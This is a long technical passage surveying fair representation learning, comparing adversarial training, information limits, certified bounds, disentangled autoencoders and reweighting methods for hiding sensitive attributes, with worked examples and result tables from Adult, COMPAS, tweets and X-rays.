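Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence that noise helps hide s. Noisy encoders generally predicted the label less accurately, so they may have hidden s partly by discarding information in general. The experiment also compared scores with chance, an AUC of 0.5, but on Adult the label alone can predict s with an AUC of up to 0.60. A score somewhat above 0.5 therefore need not mean that a method failed to remove the within-label leak.

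The study also found that the eight methods made about equally fair decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial network's predictions treated the groups similarly at high fairness weights, yet the attack still detected race in the network's representation. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when the label y and the sensitive attribute s correlate, a weak classifier trained on the representation z will look fair because it predicts y badly. If a recipient trains a better classifier on the same z, its predictions will be less fair.

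### What a failed probe proves

If a probe predicts the sensitive attribute better than its baseline on new data, this shows that the representation leaks the attribute, and the true leak is at least as large as the one measured. If the probe does not beat its baseline, there may still be a leak that another kind of probe, or the same probe with more data, could detect. This negative result is stronger evidence if the same probe succeeds on a comparable representation that has no protection against leakage.

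*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) reports a control that tests the probe on unprotected representations. It studies language models that two parties train together, and the probe's target is word fragments instead of a sensitive attribute. On one unprotected representation, the probe identified up to 28.5% of the fragments, compared with 4.4% for a constant guess. On another, it beat the constant guess by only 0.7 percentage points, about the same margin as when the researchers shuffled the answers. If they had tested a defence only on that second representation, the probe's failure would have looked like evidence that the defence worked.

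### Certified upper limits

A certificate bounds how well any probe can do, including probes nobody has tried. Balunović and colleagues begin with the best possible probe, which predicts whichever group has the higher density at a given representation z. A yes-or-no rule on z may select a larger share of one group than of the other. Let Δ be the largest difference in these shares over all such rules. If the groups are equally large, the best probe has accuracy (1 + Δ)/2.

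For an ordinary network, nobody can compute these densities, because many inputs may lead to the same z. A normalizing flow is a network that one can run backwards, and its density follows from that of the inputs:

log p(z|s) = log p(x|s) + log |det(dx/dz)|, where x is the input that leads to z.

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. Balunović and colleagues train one flow for each group and make the two densities of z more similar. Each flow is one-to-one, but the two flows can map a man and a woman to the same z, so the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues doesn't apply.

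On Adult, they made every column categorical and paired men's and women's records directly instead of training flows. The bound was 61.1%, and the strongest attack they tried reached 59.6%.

The bound is exact only if p(x|s) is known, and in practice p(x|s) has to be estimated. If each group's estimate is off by at most ε/2 in the probability of any event, the true Δ can exceed the calculated one by at most ε. But ε is usually impossible to compute. Balunović and colleagues therefore checked their bounds by training probes on real data, which brings back the weakness that certificates are supposed to remove. The encoder also needs each person's s as an input. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* avoids that requirement with a method whose guarantee covers only linear attackers.

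Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, get rid of density estimates by letting z take only a few values. Their encoder is a decision tree, and everyone who ends up in the same leaf gets the same z. The best probe then only needs to know which group is more common in each leaf, relative to its size. Suppose three leaves contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 20%, 30% and 50% of the women. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, is

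½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 65%,

and no classifier that uses z can select one sex more than 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30 percentage points more often than the other.

These shares come from a sample, so the method replaces them with upper confidence limits for the groups' overall sizes and for the mix in every leaf. It computes the leaf limits from data that wasn't used to build the tree, then adds a margin for uncertainty about the leaves' sizes. The final bound holds with 95% confidence and requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the classifier, but the sample must be drawn independently from the population in which others will use z.

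On the Health dataset, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had a measured gap of 26.2 points between age groups, and the representation's certified maximum was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Several had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below the maximum. The certified maximum can also be much higher than the measured gap. When they reused representations for a different prediction on the same patients, the maximum was 73 points for one classifier with a gap of at most 20.

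The bound tightens with more data and loosens with more leaves, because each leaf then contains fewer people. Running the same procedure separately for each value of y can certify the within-label leak, but this also reduces the number of people per leaf.

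## Adversaries, information limits and divided latent spaces

The MMD penalty compares groups with a fixed formula. Other training-time defences replace it with a network trained to predict the sensitive attribute s, an upper limit on the mutual information I(z;s), or an architecture that stores s apart from the rest of the representation.

### Training against an adversary

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey trained four networks together. An encoder computes z, a decoder rebuilds x from z, a classifier predicts y from z, and an adversary predicts s from z. If a(s|z) is the probability that the adversary assigns to a person's true group, the objective is

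α × (error in rebuilding x) + β × E[log a(s|z)] + γ × (error in predicting y).

Training adjusts the adversary to raise this number and the other three networks to lower it. The middle term is never positive, and it approaches zero as the adversary improves. No adversary could learn anything about the sensitive attribute from a constant z, so the other two terms have to keep z informative.

Ideally, the adversary would reach its optimum after every change to the encoder. That is unrealistic, so Edwards and Storkey alternated single training steps between the two networks. They found that the networks have to stay roughly matched, because a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients and a bad one gives it uninformative gradients. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when the adversary's accuracy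 fell below one such as 60%.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, left out the decoder and updated all the networks at once, using a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradients sent back to the encoder by a negative number, so the same training step that improves the adversary changes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

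Xie and colleagues also worked out what happens if every network is as good as possible. The adversary then outputs the true p(s|z), the classifier outputs the true p(y|z), and the encoder maximises

I(z;y) − γ I(z;s).

A single representation z can optimize both terms if the label y and the sensitive attribute s are independent, but if they are correlated, the terms conflict and γ determines the trade-off.

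Xie and colleagues used γ = 1 on Adult. With that value, the exact label, z = y, is an optimal representation when the input determines the label, because I(z;y) − I(z;s) equals I(z;y|s) − I(z;s|y), which cannot exceed H(y|s), and z = y reaches that maximum. Even with a perfect adversary, the best representation would then keep the whole label-only leak, which is 0.037 bits on Adult, and remove only the within-label leak. Removing the label-only leak as well requires a larger γ.

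Training can fall short of this optimum even when the label and the sensitive attribute are independent, as identity and lighting are in the Yale B photographs. On these photographs, the method of Xie and colleagues raised accuracy for identity to 89%, but a probe still recognised the lighting 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, changed the adversary's training score to the share of men it labels as men, plus the share of women it labels as women, minus 1. Always answering "man" scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1, whatever the sizes of the groups. An adversary that sees only the true income label in Adult and answers "man" for high earners and "woman" for everyone else scores 0.310 + 0.887 − 1 = 0.197, which is the base-rate gap.

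This score limits the unfairness of every later classifier that uses z. Suppose such a classifier selects men 15 percentage points more often than women. An adversary that predicts "man" for everyone the classifier selects would score exactly 0.15, so the best adversary scores at least that much. If the best adversary scores 0.05, no classifier using z can have a gap above 5 points. However, the proof applies only to the best possible adversary, and the one found in training may be weaker.

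Madras and colleagues tested whether the protection carries over to new tasks. They trained an encoder on the Health data to hide whether a patient was over 70. The adversary also received the label, so the training aimed to make the representation independent of age group among patients with the same label. They then reused the representation to predict ten medical conditions. Differences in error rates between the age groups were on average about 20% smaller than with a model trained directly on the data, and the method was the fairest of five on seven of the ten conditions. But a separate network could still predict the age group from the representation for 76.1% of patients, compared with 78.7% from an unprotected representation and about 74% from always guessing the more common group.

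### Why defeating one adversary is not enough

An adversary, like any probe, can only underestimate a leak. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that the adversarial approach therefore gives no upper bound on the leak. Training can push the adversary's estimate to zero while the representation still leaks a lot of information about the sensitive attribute.

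In an extreme example, z is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary has learned to classify positive values as male. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone, even though z still fully reveals sex. As the adversary relearns and the encoder swaps the signs again, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, but a probe trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time.

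Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a milder version of this in small networks that read tweets. The networks predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing the label or the attribute would be right half the time, and the label said nothing about the attribute. The "race" labels came from another model's estimate, based on wording and location. After adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, did better:

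| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment task, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

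Elazar and Goldberg then made the label correlate with the attribute, so that one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other group 80% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, where sentiment does not predict race. The attacker's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.5% without an adversary, and from 56.0% to 60.6% with one. The correlation therefore increased the leak within each label, and the adversary removed only part of that leak.

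Stronger adversaries did not remove the leak. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy in the balanced sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. With the correlated label, larger adversaries made the leak worse, with attacker accuracy of 63.8% to 69.4%. The encoder had not hidden race even in the tweets used for training, since attackers did well on those too. The tweets whose race label attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training had updated those words too few times to remove their association with one group.

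Rescaling a representation is sometimes enough to let an attacker recover the sensitive attribute. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) found this for MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. On Adult, a network like the training adversary could predict sex from z only after they subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Adding a similar normalisation step to the adversary during training made little difference.

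*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) offers a way to stabilise adversarial training and suggests using a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

### An adversary for tables it has not seen

Adversarial methods usually need new training for each dataset and attribute. Kenfack and colleagues instead trained one network, FairTFM, to hide whichever attribute the user names. FairTFM is a version of the small tabular model described at the start, which uses labelled example rows to make predictions on a new table.

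Training used 300,000 synthetic tables of 150 rows each. For each table, the procedure picked a random column as s, removed it from the inputs and, if it was numerical, cut it into groups. The network received y and s for the example rows but neither for the rows it had to predict. One output predicted y, and another predicted s through a gradient reversal layer, with its loss weighted by λ. Because s changed from table to table, the network had to infer from the examples which information to suppress. A bank can therefore mark gender as sensitive in its example rows without retraining the model or knowing the gender of new clients.

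On the Alabama income data, the probe's average AUC for the sensitive attributes was 0.542 with λ = 25, compared with 0.746 for the ordinary network's representation and 0.783 for the input columns. Kenfack and colleagues call their probes linear but used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the test could detect nonlinear leaks. However, they used only one type of probe, and their reported dataset sizes imply that they trained it on data from fewer than 2,000 people.

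Label prediction suffered little at a low weight. With λ = 0.7, a probe for income scored 0.805, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary representation. The cost of the stronger setting shows in the model's own predictions on 120 census tasks and 12 tasks from other sources:

| Tasks | λ | Accuracy | AUC for the label | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 census tasks | 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 |
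| 120 census tasks | 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 |
| 12 other tasks | 0.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 4.9 |
| 12 other tasks | 25 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.1 |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points in both sets of tasks when s nearly disappeared at λ = 25. The good label score at λ = 0.7 does not reflect this loss.

Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of the sensitive attribute given the label. But their adversary does not receive the label of the person whose attribute it predicts, so a high λ also penalises information about the attribute that leaks only through the label. This may explain part of the lost accuracy.

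### Limiting the information without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues replaced the adversary with an upper limit on I(z;s). Their derivation starts from an identity:

I(z;s) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|s) + I(z;s|x).

The last term is zero if the encoder computes z from x and independent noise alone, because s then says nothing more about z once x is known. The encoder must therefore not receive s, unlike the one in the variational fair autoencoder. The middle term equals H(x|s) − H(x|z,s), and no decoder p(x|z,s) can have an average loss below H(x|z,s). Together, these facts give

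I(z;s) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|s) − E[log p(x|z,s)].

H(x|s) depends only on the data, so it stays constant during training. Of the other two terms, one penalizes all information about x, and the other rewards information that helps a decoder that is also given s. Because the decoder already has s, encoding s adds to the penalty without increasing the reward.

Suppose x consists of a person's sex and whether they are married, where the two are independent and each has two equally likely values. If z contains both, it holds 2 bits of information about x, but a decoder that already knows the sex gains only 1 bit from z. The leak is the difference, 1 bit. If z contains only marital status, it holds 1 bit about x and the decoder gains that same bit, so the leak is zero.

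A weak decoder makes the calculated limit too high, so training may remove more information than necessary. That error is safer than underestimating the leak, which is what happens with a weak adversary. But nobody knows H(x|s) exactly for real data, so the value of the penalty does not show how large the remaining leak is.

Calculating I(z;x) also requires averaging everyone's posteriors. Moyer and colleagues instead compared the posteriors of each pair of people in a batch, which gives a higher value and so is still a valid upper limit. The penalty pulls all the posteriors together, while the reconstruction term keeps people's posteriors apart if they differ in ways that s does not explain.

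For prediction tasks, they added a classifier to the objective. They then attacked the result and two earlier methods with newly trained networks of up to three hidden layers. On Adult, the table in their paper gives:

| Method | Accuracy for income | Attacker's accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 83.1% | 88.8% |
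| Moyer and colleagues | 84.2% | 77.6% |

Both earlier methods had looked successful when tested with logistic regression. Moyer and colleagues reproduced that result for the variational fair autoencoder, but could not reproduce its resistance to stronger attackers. The penalty's weight probably matters too, because the automated attack used by Cerrato and colleagues did little better than chance on this model when fairness had a high weight.

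The new method leaked less without losing accuracy, but it still leaked. As shown earlier, knowing someone's income class does not improve the best guess of their sex in the Adult dataset, so the 10 points of accuracy above the constant guess must come from within-label leakage. On the much smaller German dataset, the three methods did about equally well.

### What noise in the representation contributes

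The limit depends on noise in the encoder. An encoder without noise always gives the same z for the same input. Suppose one gives every man z = 0.001 and every woman z = −0.001. An adversary may learn almost nothing from such a small difference, but rescaling z makes the two groups obvious. Gupta and colleagues found this weakness in noiseless encoders.

With random noise of standard deviation 1 added, a probe gets an AUC of only 0.5006 from the same difference between men and women. Rescaling does not help the probe because it enlarges the noise as well.

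Noise alone does not protect the attribute, because the encoder could move the groups' averages as far apart as 1,000 and −1,000. The penalty on I(z;x) discourages this. With a standard bell curve as the prior, moving the averages to 1 and −1 adds about 0.72 bits per person to the penalty and raises the probe's AUC to 0.92. Training will separate the groups this way only if doing so improves the prediction or the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. The protection also requires that recipients get only one noisy draw, as explained earlier.

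### Replacing the decoder with a comparison

A decoder has to model every detail of x, which is hard for complex data. Gupta and colleagues estimate I(z;x|s) without one. For each person, a function f scores how well z matches x, and training compares that score with those for the representations of M people in the same group, including the person's own:

I(z;x|s) ≥ E[ f(z,x,s) − log( (1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ,x,s) ) ].

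The right-hand side is high when f can pick out the person's own z. Everyone in the comparison has the same s, so information about s does not help. Subtracting this estimate from an upper limit on I(z;x) gives an upper limit on I(z;s) with no unknown constant. However, the estimate can never exceed log M, so if a batch contains few members of a small group, the estimate may miss much of the legitimate information in z and make the leak look larger than it is.

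Gupta and colleagues also changed the reward for predicting y. During training, their classifier receives s along with z, so encoding the part of y that s already predicts earns no extra reward. This reduces the incentive to leak s through the label, just as giving s to a decoder reduces leakage through the inputs. On the Adult dataset, the change sharply reduced the gap in positive predictions with only a slight loss of accuracy, whereas rewarding I(z;y) lost more accuracy for the same reduction. The change can backfire if z is useful only in combination with s, because classifiers that later use z do not receive s.

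They also proved that a limit on I(z;s) limits the gap in positive predictions for every classifier that uses z. The guarantee is loose. In Adult, the true label carries 0.037 bits about sex and has a gap of 19.7 points, but for 0.037 bits their formula guarantees only a gap of at most about 48 points.

In their main experiments, Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight on I(z;x|s) because this gave better results. The penalty is then no longer an upper limit on I(z;s), since it can fall when z gains information about x even if the leak stays the same. A guarantee for the finished encoder would require recalculating the limit with the original weights.

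### Giving the attribute its own coordinates

When a decoder receives s separately, the model describes each person with s from the dataset and z from the encoder. Moyer and colleagues demonstrated this split with handwritten digits, using the digit as s. By changing only s, they made the decoder draw a different digit with a similar slant and stroke thickness, although some styles did not transfer.

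A divided autoencoder computes two sets of latent coordinates from x: b, which is meant to hold the sensitive attribute s, and z, which holds the rest. Training needs to make b predict s, make b and z together rebuild x, and keep b and z independent. Without the independence requirement, z could contain a second copy of s. To hide the attribute, the user deletes b and passes on z.

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) extends this to several attributes at once. After training, a user can remove sex, age or both by changing the corresponding coordinates, without knowing anyone's sex or age. An ordinary adversary would need a separate training run for each combination. The paper reports that, at a given accuracy, its method gives more equal predictions than other methods that separate factors.

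A correlation between y and s makes a clean split costly. If b determines s and z is independent of b, then z is also independent of s. It follows that

I(z;y) ≤ I(z;y|s) ≤ H(y|s) = H(y) − I(y;s).

The representation therefore lacks at least as much information about the label y as y shares with s. Keeping that information in z leaks s, while storing it in b means the user loses it when deleting b. On Adult, the minimum loss is only 0.037 bits of the label's 0.81. In data where nearly all the patients with a disease are women, the representation could lose almost all information about the label.

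Methods that look for independent factors without labels for s have a further problem, because correlated traits are not independent. Suppose two traits, u and v, are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference are independent, so such a method may settle on those as its coordinates. The sum accounts for 80% of the variance in each trait and the difference for 20%. If the user deletes either coordinate, the other still reveals something about both traits.

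Labels for u can tie one coordinate to u. The remainder, which is independent of u, is then v − 0.6u and accounts for only 64% of the variance in v. The user can remove u completely, but this also removes the part of v that is correlated with u.

Some autoencoders require the two parts to be orthogonal, but that does not avoid this difficulty. Orthogonality constrains the directions of the coordinates, and people's values on them can still be correlated. For example, tall people tend to be heavier, even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes.

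*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) studies the easier case, in which y and s are independent. Even then, general-purpose representations could lead to substantial unfairness when the observations depended on both variables. Across many trained models, better separation of the underlying factors was consistently correlated with fairer predictions, and this seemed to hold after accounting for accuracy. We cannot infer from this correlation how well separation works when y and s are correlated.

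Another approach separates predictive from nuisance information and penalises any nuisance information left in the predictive part. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (2022) reports that combining the two steps improved both average and worst-case accuracy. The two-part network of Jaiswal and colleagues also did well on Yale B, where no correlation prevented a clean separation.

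### What the approaches need and what they guarantee

Gupta and colleagues compared six methods by how many combinations of high accuracy and small gaps each could achieve. A score of 1 would mean that a method covers every combination the data allow. They gave all the methods eight-number representations and networks of similar size, then trained several kinds of classifier on each representation. The results for Adult were:

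| Method | Approach | Logistic regression | Network with two hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Information limit, comparison | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| Moyer and colleagues | Information limit, decoder | 0.192 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| MIFR | Loose information limit and adversary | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Madras and colleagues | Adversary | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
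| MaxEnt-ARL | Adversary | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversary | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

The method of Madras and colleagues came second with logistic regression but lost more than half its score with the more flexible classifiers, as one would expect if the adversary had hidden the attribute only from simple models. The comparison-based method had the highest score in every column, but the researchers were testing their own method. The decoder-based information limit did worse with logistic regression than one of the adversarial methods, so avoiding an adversary does not guarantee a good result.

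The approaches generally need s for training, but they differ in whether they also need it to make predictions. The encoders of Xie and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues take s as an input, so a lender that does not record race cannot use them. The encoders of Moyer and colleagues, of Gupta and colleagues and of the flexibly fair autoencoder do not need s.

Adversarial methods adapt most easily to different kinds of attribute. An adversary can predict one of many groups or a number such as age, whereas the comparison used by Gupta and colleagues needs several people with the same value of s in each batch. The adversarial method of Madras and colleagues is an exception, because its score works only for two groups. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) adds an adversary to an autoencoder whose decoder receives s, for attributes that may be categorical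 or continuous. The adversary enforces the independence between the representation and s that the autoencoder assumes but does not guarantee.

Adversarial training is the least stable of these approaches. When Elazar and Goldberg raised the adversary's weight to 5, the network could no longer predict sentiment better than chance. Madras and colleagues blamed instability for their method's uneven results. An information limit avoids training networks against each other, but the user must still choose the weights, and each choice normally requires a new training run. Gupta and colleagues reduced the training needed by changing the weight in small steps and briefly retraining the same model each time. They covered 30 settings in 780 passes through the data instead of 6,000, with equally good results.

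Only the information limit gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding the best attacker, and on the Adult dataset that guarantee is too loose to rule out large gaps. A divided autoencoder has no guarantee unless someone can show that its two parts are independent, which is as hard as showing that z does not reveal s. All three kinds of encoder therefore need to be tested with new probes, just as an unprotected encoder does.

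## Removing only what the label does not already reveal

Most of the methods so far push the representation z toward the same distribution in every group, which also removes information about the label y when y correlates with the sensitive attribute s. Label-conditional independence avoids this conflict by requiring the distribution of z to match across groups only among people who share a label. This allows z to reveal what y already reveals about s, but nothing more.

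Suppose two hospitals each scan 100 patients for a disease, and s is the hospital:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 | 40 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 |

Let z be 1 for every sick patient and 0 for everyone else. Like the perfect income predictor described earlier, this z satisfies label-conditional independence but still reveals something about s, since 75% of the patients with z = 1 come from hospital A.

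Marginal independence rules out this predictor, because a classifier that uses z would have to report disease equally often at both hospitals. If it reports 60 cases at each, at least 40 of those at B are false alarms. If it reports 20 at each, it misses at least 40 sick patients at A. Any number in between also leads to at least 40 errors across the two hospitals.

### Aiming an adversary at the label's own leak

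Akuzawa and colleagues, guided by the entropy inequality described earlier, built this target into adversarial training. As usual, a network q(s|z) learns to predict s from z, but the encoder minimises

prediction error + γ × KL(p(s|y) ‖ q(s|z)).

This encoder is trained to make the adversary's predicted probabilities equal p(s|y), whereas an ordinary encoder is trained to make the adversary's guesses as bad as possible. We can calculate p(s|y) by counting examples in the training data. In the example, the adversary should give a sick patient a 75% probability of coming from hospital A, and a healthy patient 33%.

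If a scan leaves the diagnosis uncertain, the adversary's single guess cannot match both numbers. For a z equally common among sick and healthy patients, the penalty is lowest when the adversary predicts 54%, the average of the two. Someone could infer the same 54% for the hospital if z revealed it only through the diagnosis.

Akuzawa and colleagues measured accuracy on values of s that were absent from training, such as new users or a new artistic style. To isolate the effect of the target, they also trained a version that aims for p(s), the overall mix of groups, whatever the label:

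| Data (s) | No adversary | Ordinary adversary | Target p(s) | Target p(s\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, version 1 (rotation) | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Digits, version 2 (rotation) | 92.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Digits, version 3 (rotation) | 90.6% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Pictures (style) | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Phone sensors (user) | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
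| Emotional speech (actor) | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

The label-dependent target did better than the target p(s) on every dataset, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. For speech, the whole gain comes from one of the ten actors, on whom the version with the label-dependent target scored 74.3% and the version with target p(s) scored 64.7%. Averaged over the other nine actors, the version with target p(s) was slightly ahead.

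The dig ​it results are better evidence that the correlation between y and s matters. The researchers made the digits 0 to 4 rarer at some rotations and kept 5 to 9 equally common at all of them. With upright digits held out for testing, the new target helped 0 to 4 more than 5 to 9 in versions 1 and 3. In version 2, where the correlation was weaker than in version 1, it helped 5 to 9 slightly more.

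The new target was also less sensitive to the weight γ. An ordinary adversary sometimes outperformed it with a well-chosen weight, but validation data was not a reliable way to choose that weight. All these figures measure prediction for new values of s, not how well a probe can recover s.

### Comparing groups within each label

In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) used two adversaries, one to tell the groups apart among people with a positive label and the other to do so among people with a negative label. They also trained the classifier to minimize its balanced error, the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

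Even when a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the groups' overall error rates can differ, because the groups contain different shares of positives. For such a classifier, Zhao and colleagues derive

difference in overall error = base-rate gap × |false-positive rate − false-negative rate|.

The example classifier for Adult in an earlier section selected 60% of high earners and 5% of low earners of either sex. It is therefore wrong about 40% of high earners and 5% of low earners, a difference of 35 percentage points. Because the share of high earners is 19.7 percentage points higher among men than among women, the classifier is wrong about men 0.197 × 0.35 = 6.9 percentage points more often. Men and women would have the same overall error rate if the classifier were wrong equally often about high and low earners.

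On Adult, the other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested left a gap of about 12 points between the groups' overall error rates. Their method nearly eliminated this gap at the highest fairness weight, but it made more errors in total, because only a quarter of the people are high earners and the balanced error gives mistakes about them extra weight. On COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common, their method lost the least accuracy of the fair methods.

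Another approach states the goal in bits. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, maximise

I(z;y) − β I(z;s|y).

Xie and colleagues' objective subtracts I(z;s), so a large enough weight removes information about the label. If the penalty is I(z;s|y) instead, z = y incurs no penalty, however large β is. Galstyan and colleagues note that I(z;s|y) equals I(s;{z,y}) − I(s;y). Since the data fix the last term, they penalise the dependence between s and the pair {z,y}, which they measure with HSIC. This is an approximation, because the identity holds for mutual information but not exactly for HSIC.

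They tested it on handwritten 5s, 6s and 9s. In training, each digit came in two colours that no other digit had, so a z independent of colour could not identify the digit. With a marginal penalty, the network took up to 30 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy on all the tests. With the label-conditional penalty, accuracy rose from the start.

With many settings, however, the network later began to predict the digit from its colour. Label-conditional independence allows this, because if z is the same for both colours of 5, it has no within-label leak, even if the network predicted the digit entirely from the colour. When Galstyan and colleagues chose the model with the best accuracy on familiar colours, it scored 100% on those, 80% on new colours, and 34% when they swapped colours between digits. A model chosen by its accuracy on new colours scored about 96% on all three, but choosing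 it that way requires images in new colours.

Label-conditional penalties are also harder to estimate. A batch of 100 people from Adult contains fewer than four high-earning women on average, which is too few to compare with high-earning men. If the label is a number, such as blood pressure, few people in a batch share the same value.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, reduce this problem by conditioning on y before training. They use a separate set of examples to learn to predict s from y, then subtract that prediction from s. In the hospital example, let s be 1 for hospital A and 0 for B. The prediction for a sick patient is 0.75, so the remainder is 0.25 for a sick patient from A and −0.75 for one from B. Among sick patients, these remainders add up to zero (60 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.75), so z = y is uncorrelated with them.

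During training, the penalty measures how features of z vary together with the remainders. It also multiplies the remainders by features of y, so that opposite leaks in two label classes do not cancel out. Pogodin and colleagues prove that, with rich enough features and unlimited data, the penalty is zero exactly when z satisfies label-conditional independence. An alternative kernel penalty needs three such prediction steps and must repeat two of them for every batch.

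### Reweighting the examples

A designer can instead remove the correlation from the training data, by giving each example the weight

w(y,s) = p(y) p(s) / p(y,s).

The weight is the share of examples that would have this combination if y and s were independent, divided by the share that actually have it. In the hospital example, 40% of patients are sick and half come from A, so 20% would be sick patients from A if the two were independent. The actual share is 30%, so the weight is 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67.

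| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Sick, hospital B | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |

Both hospitals now have a weighted base rate of 40%, so z = y is marginally independent of the hospital. The designer can then add a marginal penalty, such as the MMD, without penalizing the representation for encoding the label.

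Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combined these weights with an MMD penalty. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a sample in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They then tested the networks on similar data and on data where sex and pneumonia were unrelated. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia, averaged over five runs:

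| Training | Same correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Label-conditional MMD penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Combining the weights with the MMD penalty worked best when the correlation disappeared. Without the weights, the MMD penalty also penalizes information about pneumonia itself, and Makar and colleagues prove that this can bias the model. They suspect that the label-conditional penalty did worse than the combination because it is hard to estimate from small batches.

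Weights alone make training depend on a few unusual cases. With 30% of patients ill, these percentages imply that women made up a quarter of the sample. Healthy women have a weight of 7 and women with pneumonia 0.33, so each healthy woman counts 21 times as much as each woman with pneumonia.

A marginal penalty on weighted data still misses one kind of within-label leak. In the earlier exclusive-or example, every weight is 1 and the penalty is zero, yet y and z together reveal s. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weights but penalises the dependence between s and the pair of z and y, which equals the within-label leak on the weighted data.

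Puli and colleagues also show why weighted training may also need a penalty. Suppose the input consists of two noisy measurements, y − s and y + s. Their sum depends only on y. But if y + s is much less noisy than y − s, a model trained on weighted data will rely mainly on y + s, and its predictions will go wrong when the relationship between y and s changes.

The tests of the method used data in which the correlation had been reversed. In the bird pictures and X-rays, s was the image border, which shows the background or the traces of a particular scanner. A separate model estimated the weights because hardly any two borders are the same.

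| Task | Ordinary: same correlation | Ordinary: reversed | Weights and penalty: same correlation | Weights and penalty: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Water birds and land birds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Pneumonia, X-rays from two datasets | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

For the digits, 75% is the best possible score without using colour. On the X-rays, Puli and colleagues' method did better than the ordinary network but still scored only 11 points above guessing.

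Weights can be enough when s and y leave separate traces in the input. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added a strip of red or blue noise to pictures of digits and correlated its colour with the label. A probe predicting the colour scored 0.996 on an ordinary network's representation and 0.486, about chance, on that of a network trained on balanced data. When another nuisance variable was correlated with both the colour and the label, balancing only the colour left the probe's score at 0.665.

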